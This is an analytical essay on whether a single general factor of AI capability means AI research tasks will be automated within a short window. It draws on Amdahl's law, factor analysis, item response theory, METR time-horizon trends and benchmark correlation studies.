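# Single-factor accounts of AI capability and whether AI research tasks will be automated together

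## What a single-factor account claims and why the last research tasks matter

A single-factor account of AI capability holds that one underlying quantity predicts how well an AI system will do on almost any intellectual task. The idea comes from the study of human intelligence, and it interests people who forecast AI progress because of what it implies about automating AI research. If one quantity governs success at all the jobs AI researchers do, and that quantity is rising fast, AI systems may become able to do all of those jobs within a short period. But if success depends on several abilities that developers have to train separately, AI systems might do most of the work for years while people still do the rest.

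Improving an AI model involves quite different tasks. A researcher proposes an idea, plans an experiment, writes the code, launches it on a cluster of chips, fixes what breaks, interprets the results and decides what to pursue next. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about this work for *Automation of AI R&D*. They judged coding, debugging and monitoring training runs easier to automate than high-level planning and analyzing results. High-level planning took up relatively little of their time, but they considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

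Later accounts divide AI research in similar ways. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divided it into four levels, in rough order of difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research, which it defines as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, but large gaps remained in how well they chose goals.

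### Amdahl's law

A piece of arithmetic from computer science shows why the leftover tasks carry so much weight. Gene Amdahl published it in 1967 to describe how much a program gains when a computer runs part of it in parallel, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work that people share with AI. Suppose a project is a series of steps, and automation reaches steps that used to take up a fraction f of the total time. If those steps now run s times faster and nothing else changes, then

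speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without bound, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). This limit depends only on the share of work that has not been automated.

| Share of the work automated (f) | Automated steps 10 times faster | Automated steps 100 times faster | Automated steps instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

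If a project takes 100 days of human work and AI does half of it instantly, 50 days remain. If AI does 90%, 10 days remain, and if it does 99%, one day remains. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum possible speedup by ten, as much as automating the first 90% did. When AI can do only a small share of the work, making it faster hardly helps. In a hardware design example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), AI makes a stage that takes 20% of the time 20 times faster, but the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. So when research becomes much faster depends mostly on when AI systems can do the last few tasks.

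Anthropic has already met the effect. Once its AI systems were producing far more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

In the formula, f is a share of the time that research took before automation, so the company's 80% can't be used as f. The 80% is a share of lines of code, and by Anthropic's own account some of what Claude does is work that nobody would otherwise have done. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure with the same problem, a rise from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026 in the proportion of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision.

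If choosing a direction takes only 5% of researchers' time, as Owen's finding about planning suggests, research could run up to 20 times faster even if AI never learned to do it. Anthropic makes roughly this argument when it says that progress would still compound if people kept setting the direction and handed over everything else. But that 5% may grow. When experiments are cheap, researchers have more results to interpret and more options to choose between, and Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue. Toner and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Some of the remaining time is also spent waiting. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and better judgement does not directly shorten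 them.

Amdahl's formula is strict in another respect, since it allows no trade between one kind of work and another. Real research allows some. A commenter in the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that excellent choices of experiment can partly make up for slow coding, while holding that the slowest step can still limit the whole. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one input makes up for less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a continuum of tasks with σ between 0 and 1, so that the tasks are complements. Suppose that AI does a share f of such tasks in unlimited quantity and the human researchers all move to the rest. The ceiling on the speedup then works out at

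1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling. At σ = 0.5, 90% coverage allows a speedup of up to 100 instead of 10, so the last tasks still limit the speedup, but much less. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, another economic model, also makes the pace of research depend on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on how strongly hard-to-automate tasks would constrain AI research, so any speedup a forecaster derives this way rests on an assumption about that constraint.

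### Latent variables, factors and thresholds

Whether the last research tasks are automated soon after the first is partly a statistical question. The vocabulary of the single-factor account comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single variable, g or "general intelligence", explained the pattern.

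Spearman's g is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the scores it should explain. Factor analysis is the standard way to look for one. In the simplest case the analyst assumes that, for each test,

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the latent variable, and each person or AI system has some amount of it. The loading measures how strongly a test's scores depend on the factor. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to the test, such as a confusing answer format. If the analyst allows several factors, each test has a loading on each of them. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) estimated that a set of mathematics problems had a loading of 0.96 on a factor they interpreted as reasoning and 0.04 on one they interpreted as comprehension. For questions about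 books and film scripts, the two loadings were −0.05 and 0.86. A general factor is a single factor on which all or nearly all the tests in a set have positive loadings.

AI researchers often use a closely related method, principal component analysis, instead. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across systems, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this method has no remainder term, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components.

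With either method, a dominant first dimension means that scores move together, which could have more than one cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly. Many psychologists accept that the regularity exists but reject the idea that a single capacity causes it.

Factor analysis deals with scores on whole tests. For single tasks, where a system either succeeds or fails, psychologists use item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the items together. Its basic curve is

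P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the system's ability, and b is the task's difficulty threshold, measured on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, P is one half. The task's discrimination, a, is how sharply success depends on ability near the threshold. With a = 1, a system one unit above the threshold succeeds 73% of the time and a system one unit below it 27%. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. Discrimination plays much the same role as a loading in factor analysis.

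A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that other work depends on. To succeed nine times in ten, a system needs ability about 2.2/a units above the threshold, where a is the task's discrimination. AI systems therefore remain unreliable at a task with low discrimination well after they start to succeed at it.

### The argument in three premises

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting AI research tasks to fall together has three premises:

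1. One variable predicts an AI system's success across tasks, including all the tasks of AI research.
2. The research tasks have difficulty thresholds close together on that variable.
3. The variable grows fast relative to the spread of those thresholds.

If all three hold, there is a short automation window, which is the calendar time between the first and the last research task reaching a set success rate.

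The first premise has to hold for work that existing tests barely measure, above all the choice of research directions, and therefore requires more than a correlation among those tests. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs of their ladder, so a variable that summarises benchmark scores well could still predict performance on those rungs poorly.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Physical strength predicts both who can lift 20 kilograms and who can lift 200, but getting from one to the other takes years of training. Similarly, even strong evidence for a general factor does not show how far apart the thresholds are for debugging and for choosing a research programme. The second premise also has the least direct evidence, since Chan and colleagues report a lack of data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard.

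The third premise concerns time. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which Open Philanthropy published, has the same form. In that model, takeoff time is roughly distance divided by average speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to go from an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do essentially all of them. Even if thresholds are widely spread, the window can be short if ability rises quickly enough.

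The argument also needs a definition of the variable. One candidate is the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Another is a composite index of benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To build the ECI, the research organisation Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale and fits a logistic curve from that scale to the scores on each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a single number in its baseline model of AI improving itself. It names these two as common measures of capability but warns that both have flaws.

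A looser candidate is general agentic competence, the ability to sustain a plan over a long piece of work and recover from errors. It is arguably the closest to what research requires, and the hardest to define precisely. Toner and colleagues list handling long tasks and "messy" tasks, those with vague specifications or hard-to-measure success, among the likely prerequisites for a high degree of automation. They found few metrics for these tasks apart from METR's.

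The meaning of the second premise depends on which candidate variable is used. If the variable is the time horizon, the premise is about how long research tasks take people, and someone could check it by timing people as they do the tasks. It is not yet clear how to check the premise if the variable is agentic competence.

### Several abilities that developers train separately

The rival view is that AI capability consists of several abilities, each of which improves because developers work on it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires unrelated work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that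 can do many things. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models had learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two views disagree about research judgement, the skill of choosing questions, designing informative studies and assessing ideas when feedback is slow or unclear. On a single-factor account, it should improve along with everything else, while on the rival account it improves when somebody finds a way to train it, which slow or unclear feedback makes difficult. Toner and colleagues suggest that someone who expects slow progress might argue that the tasks AI is now taking over may differ systematically from the rest, for instance because they are unusually easy to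 specify and assess. If so, quick progress on those tasks only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner. Anthropic allows that "research taste" may be one more thing that AI systems fail at for a time and then get good at, or it may be something that more compute and data cannot supply.

Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven AI ability could affect the pace of progress. In one of their models, training relies on two algorithms, and AI can help improve only one of them. If the total compute required is the sum of what each algorithm needs, the algorithm AI can't help improve soon accounts for most of it, and further improvements to the other reduce the total by less and less. As in Amdahl's law, the unimproved part limits the overall gain, so the result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI starts to help with both algorithms.

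Even if the abilities are separate, the wait for the last research tasks to be automated might still be short. Developers choose what to train, and AI research is the work they know best. Chan and colleagues observe that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and a strong commercial reason to automate them. A company that trained every research skill at the same time might bring them all up to standard within a year or two of each other, even without a common factor.

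## What one factor would and would not imply about timing

If one variable does govern success at every task in AI research, AI systems will master the tasks in order of difficulty. But the levels of that variable the tasks require may still be far apart, just as lifting 200 kilograms takes much more strength than lifting 20.

In the extreme case, which psychologists call a Guttman scale, every threshold is perfectly sharp, so a test-taker passes every task whose threshold is below their ability and no others. A single factor then explains the results completely, because the number of tasks a system passes determines which ones it passes. Yet the results contain no information about how far apart the tasks are in difficulty, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A system that passes ten tasks is ahead of one that passes nine, but the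 tenth task could be barely harder than the ninth or enormously harder.

On real tasks, the success rate rises more gradually around the threshold, so even the order in which tasks are automated can depend on the success rate a forecaster requires. For example, one task might have a threshold of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and another a threshold of 2 and a discrimination of 2. AI reaches 50% success on the first task earlier, but it reaches 90% on the second task earlier, at an ability of 3.1 compared with 4.4 for the first.

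### A formula for the window

Turning an order into dates requires a variable with a known rate of growth, and the time horizon is the obvious candidate. Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of H₀ today and the horizon doubles every D months. After t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/D). It therefore reaches a task that takes people L hours after D × log2(L/H₀) months. Work this out for the first and last research tasks, subtract one from the other, and H₀ drops out:

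W = D × log2(H_last / H_first)

W is the automation window, and H_first and H_last are the lengths of the two tasks in human working time. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two lengths.

If the tasks range in length from one hour to one working month (167 hours), the longest is 7.4 doublings above the shortest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would put about 27 months between automating the shortest task and automating the longest. With the doubling time of roughly seven months that METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025, the gap would be about 52 months.

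| Longest task, if the shortest takes 1 hour | Doublings | Window at 3.6 months per doubling | Window at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 1 working year (2,004 hours) | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

If the last task to be automated takes a year rather than a month, automation finishes only 13 months later at the faster rate of 3.6 months per doubling. But for all the tasks to be automated within a year, the longest can be at most ten times as long as the shortest at that rate, and only 3.3 times as long at seven months per doubling. Research tasks vary much more than that, since fixing a bug may take an hour and a research programme can take years.

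H_last should probably be the length of the longest piece of research that people can't trivially split into independent parts, rather than the length of the whole programme. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a unit of work that can't be split in this way, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Any value of H_last for choosing research directions is a guess.

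Some errors in the lengths cancel. If the people timed on the tasks were all twice as slow as real researchers, both lengths are double what they should be, but their ratio is still correct. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So a forecaster may know the width of the window better than the date it opens. If more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks, however, the bias would not fully cancel and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

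The formula also treats every doubling as an equal amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They related a task's difficulty for AI to the logarithm of its human completion time, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The window would be shorter if the curve had a flat stretch among the research tasks, and longer if it had a steep one. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and the last 2.5 of the 7.4 doublings in the example lie beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the straight-line relationship to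 hold for these longer tasks.

### Reliability

To allow for success rates above 50%, the calculation needs the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses an average of about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. To succeed at a rate p, an AI system needs a 50% horizon longer than the task by this many doublings:

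ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6

To do one-hour tasks 80% of the time, a system needs a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, which is 2.3 doublings above one hour. To do them 99% of the time, it needs a 50% horizon of about 200 hours, or 7.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, 99% success on one-hour tasks comes 28 months after 50% success. That is slightly longer than the 50% horizon takes to grow from one-hour to month-long tasks.

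The one-hour tasks and the month-long tasks both reach the higher standard 28 months later, so the gap between them, W, is still 27 months. This assumes that the trends are similar across success rates. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons and expects higher success rates to follow a similar one.

If every task has the same slope, W widens only if the later tasks need higher reliability than the earlier ones. If 50% is good enough for one-hour tasks but month-long tasks need 80%, W grows from 27 months to 35, and if the month-long tasks need 99%, it grows to 54. A shallower slope on the later tasks would also widen W, even if every task needed the same reliability. With a slope of 0.3, going from 50% to 80% takes 4.6 doublings instead of 2.3.

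Later research tasks may not need higher reliability. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may matter most, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate at all could be transformative. Launching an expensive training run is more like the autopilot, while proposing research ideas is more like the breakthroughs, at least if bad ideas are easy to discard. If the one-hour tasks needed 99% reliability and the month-long tasks only 50%, AI would meet the standard for the month-long tasks first and for the one-hour tasks within about a month after that.

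Human performance is another possible standard, and it also varies with task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI system's horizon as the longest task at which it is more reliable than METR's human test-takers. The paper finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. At those rates, 7.4 doublings would take 14 months instead of 50. The 1.9-month estimate is fragile because it depends on where the curves for AI and human reliability cross as tasks get longer. Both curves fall, and if they fall at similar rates, a small shift in either moves the crossing a long way.

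A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which the system may fail every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the system again does not help with the tasks it always fails. AI will therefore be able to do every month-long research task only some time after its horizon reaches a month, and the delay depends on how much those tasks differ in difficulty.

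### Handicaps, growth rates and feedback

Even with one underlying variable, AI may be worse at some kinds of work than task length alone would predict. In the simplest case, AI's horizon on that work is k times shorter but doubles at the same rate, so AI becomes able to do each such task log2(k) doublings later. METR found horizons on visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If AI's horizon on the month-long research tasks were also 40 to 100 times shorter, the 27-month window would lengthen to 46 to 50 months.

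A handicap on a shorter task may not change the window. With a hundredfold handicap, a one-hour task is automated at the same time as a 100-hour task without one, which is still before the month-long tasks.

A slower growth rate is worse, because the gap keeps widening. Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon on all tasks today, and its horizon doubles every 3.6 months on most work but every 7.2 months on work that needs research judgement. After 27 months, it can do month-long tasks of most kinds but only 13-hour tasks that need judgement. It takes another 27 months to reach month-long judgement tasks. If its horizon on judgement tasks instead grew at the pace METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving software, doubling about every 20 months, it would take more than 12 years from the start to reach them.

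This is plausible for research. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up. Suppose the last research tasks have stayed on the seven-month trend while all other tasks have moved to a 3.6-month trend. Starting from the same one-hour horizon, the window is 52 months, the same as if nothing had accelerated.

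Feedback pulls the other way. AI systems that do part of the research speed up the work on their successors, so later doublings may take less time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

If the first doubling time, D, is 3.6 months, the 27-month window shrinks to between 19 and 20 months, and if D is seven months, the 52-month window shrinks to 38. Most of the reduction comes near the end. When D is 3.6 months, for example, the seventh doubling takes only 1.9 months. The formula can't hold for long, because at that value of D it fits infinitely many doublings into 36 months.

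Some feedback seems to have started. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check that attribution well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes any feedback that had begun by then, so only further shortening should go into the formula, to avoid counting the effect twice.

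It is uncertain whether the shortening will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but that the shortage could still do so later. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts a return to slower growth once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the 27 months would become 37.

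### What correlations leave out

Much of the evidence for a general factor consists of correlations between test scores. Two made-up examples show why these correlations are little help in predicting when AI research tasks will be automated.

Tasks can depend on a single factor and still be automated years apart if they require different levels of it. Suppose five AI systems, released a year apart, score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on debugging, and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on choosing research programmes. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. If the pass mark is 50 on both and the trend continues, AI passes debugging in year 1 and choosing research programmes in year 9.

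In the second, there are two independent abilities. Four developers each release a system in one quarter and an improved one in the next.

| Developer | Debugging, first quarter | Choosing programmes, first quarter | Debugging, second quarter | Choosing programmes, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |

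Within either quarter the correlation is zero, so a developer's score on one skill is no guide to its score on the other. But nobody reaches 50 on anything in the first quarter, and in the second quarter AI passes both tests. (Pooling the two quarters does produce a correlation, of about 0.3, but only because every developer improved at both skills.)

So a high correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a narrow window. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's average score, which removes the information about how hard the test is. In the first example, adding 40 points to every score for choosing programmes would leave the correlation at 1 but eliminate the eight-year gap.

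Factor analysis normally starts from correlations, so it also leaves out how difficult each test is. A test's loading would be the same whether AI was about to pass it or decades from doing so. For predicting timing, the difficulty thresholds that item response theory estimates are more useful than another set of high loadings.

### Two senses of "together"

People who say that research tasks will be automated together may mean that the dates will be close to one another, or that the dates will move together, all coming early if progress is faster than expected and late if it is slower. A single factor supports the second claim but not the first. If AI's horizon suddenly jumps by one doubling, every later task arrives one doubling time sooner and the gaps between tasks stay the same. If the doubling time itself falls, the gaps shrink, but a month-long task is still 7.4 doublings beyond a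 one-hour task.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, shows what dates that move together would mean in practice. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that already felt much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12. On a seven-month trend, that is nearly nine months of progress. If one factor governs all of AI research, the dates for every later task, including the choice of research directions, came forward by about six months. If software engineering is a separate ability, only the software dates moved. (The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true surprise may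 have been smaller or much larger.)

The two senses are connected, because independent errors spread dates out. Suppose that AI research needs ten separate skills, and that the best guess for all ten is the same date, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one year. The expected gap between the first skill and the last is then about 3.1 years. With two skills it is about 1.1 years, and if the errors were perfectly shared it would be zero. Evidence that skills rise and fall together therefore counts in favour of a narrower window, because shared errors remove this source of spread, but differences in average difficulty would still spread the dates out.

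### Whether the dates depend on the units

Lewis's more basic objection is that capability scales have no meaningful unit. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index are equal improvements in capability. The size of a step depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes relates capability to benchmark score. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the data fix the scale only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that any part of it can be stretched or squeezed as long as the order of the systems stays the same.

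Time horizons have the same problem. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If minutes measured capability, that one version update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings avoids this absurdity. Lewis argues for it on the grounds that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, but regards the choice as partly a matter of taste. That looks like a problem for the window formula, which divides a distance in capability by a speed.

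However, the date when an AI system crosses a task's threshold doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Let θ(t) be the system's ability at time t, b the task's threshold, and g any strictly increasing transformation of the scale. Then θ(t) ≥ b exactly when g(θ(t)) ≥ g(b), so changing the scale can change the distance to the threshold and the speed of progress, but not the crossing date. In the example with a 3.6-month doubling time, AI's horizon is about 13 hours after 13 months. That is halfway from 1 hour to 167 hours when measured in doublings and only 7% of the way when measured in hours, but on both scales the horizon reaches 167 hours after 27 months.

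This reply works for dates on a known path. A forecast also needs a rule for extending the path, and that rule depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the horizon has just gone from one hour to two in 3.6 months. Steady progress in doublings would bring it to 167 hours about 27 months after the start, while steady progress in hours would take nearly 50 years. METR compared possible trends for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours. That is an empirical reason to count in doublings. It assumes only that horizons will keep doubling at a steady pace, not that each doubling is the same amount of intelligence. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this assumption could fail on longer tasks.

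Lewis grants that setting a threshold and extrapolating a trend to it is "fine in itself", but adds that this leaves open whether the threshold means anything outside the test. Knowing when the horizon will reach 167 hours gives a date for automating month-long research only if systems with that horizon can do such research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, unlike much of the research at the far end of the window.

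## Correlations and factor analyses of benchmark scores

The claim that one variable predicts success across tasks has the most supporting data of the three premises behind a short automation window. Developers and evaluators have published scores for hundreds of AI models on dozens of benchmarks, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks (15 according to its methods notes). Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. For each pair, Epoch calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicted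 its rank on another nearly as well across categories as within them.

With only five shared models, two benchmarks that had nothing in common would still produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over all the pairs is less noisy, but it has a bias that more pairs would not remove, because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the earliest of those models would score below the latest on practically any test.

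Krakauer estimated how much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from the passage of time, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, it explained 77%, and the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So among models of the same age, those that score higher on one benchmark still tend to score higher on the others. Some effect of time may remain, because subtracting a linear trend removes only steady progress.

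Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the following months, and 64% among four released after that, by which time developers had begun training models to reason at length. The last figure is weak evidence, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would often give a first component that explains more than half the variance.

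### One scale for models and benchmarks

Correlations show that scores move together, but they don't give each model a number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to do that, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, here applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

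Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. The predictions depend on C and D only through the difference between them, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

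This method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say outright is false. Still, that number accounts for an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. Several of them do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better.

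The scale also predicts time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models for which they had both, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than simply guessing the average horizon, although it too consists of software tasks. The fitted line is

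horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, should have a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of 0.19 units of C. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so their horizons should have doubled about every four months.

The two main candidates for the single variable, the time horizon and a composite index, largely agree. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because both rise with release date, which alone would predict either of them fairly well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that developers and benchmark makers respond to each other, so a speed-up that appears in both measures may be a shared artefact of measurement.

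The method also estimates how difficult each benchmark is, which correlations don't measure. In principle, someone could put research tasks on the same scale and divide the gaps between their difficulties by 0.55 units a year to estimate how far apart they would be automated. But the estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for forecasting. Nearly every model scores close to zero on these, and the curve is flat there, so a moderately hard benchmark looks much like an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

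Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, Epoch found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. But because Epoch scales each of these to the same level as the general index, they can't show whether AI as a whole is further along in mathematics than in software.

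### Looking for a second dimension

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

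To test whether the remaining components were noise, Burnham used parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second was even borderline. Its largest positive weights were on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35). Its largest negative weights were on understanding video (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest mathematics (−0.26). Burnham named the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

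If the second component is real, it separates carrying out long practical tasks from solving hard, self-contained problems, and AI research needs both. However, it is small compared with the first component.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis, rather than a principal component analysis, on the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

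The same researchers then gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average when the models saw the puzzles as images. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that finding a single factor across ten popular benchmarks does not guarantee that scores on another test will correlate with that factor.

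In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had data on far more models, including their answers to individual questions. They used over 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks, and compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which each question loads on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 on answers held back from the fitting, compared with 0.90 for a single general factor.

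Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95, but they fitted the correlations between questions worse than any other structure tested. The general factor is needed to explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate, and the specific factors help predict individual answers.

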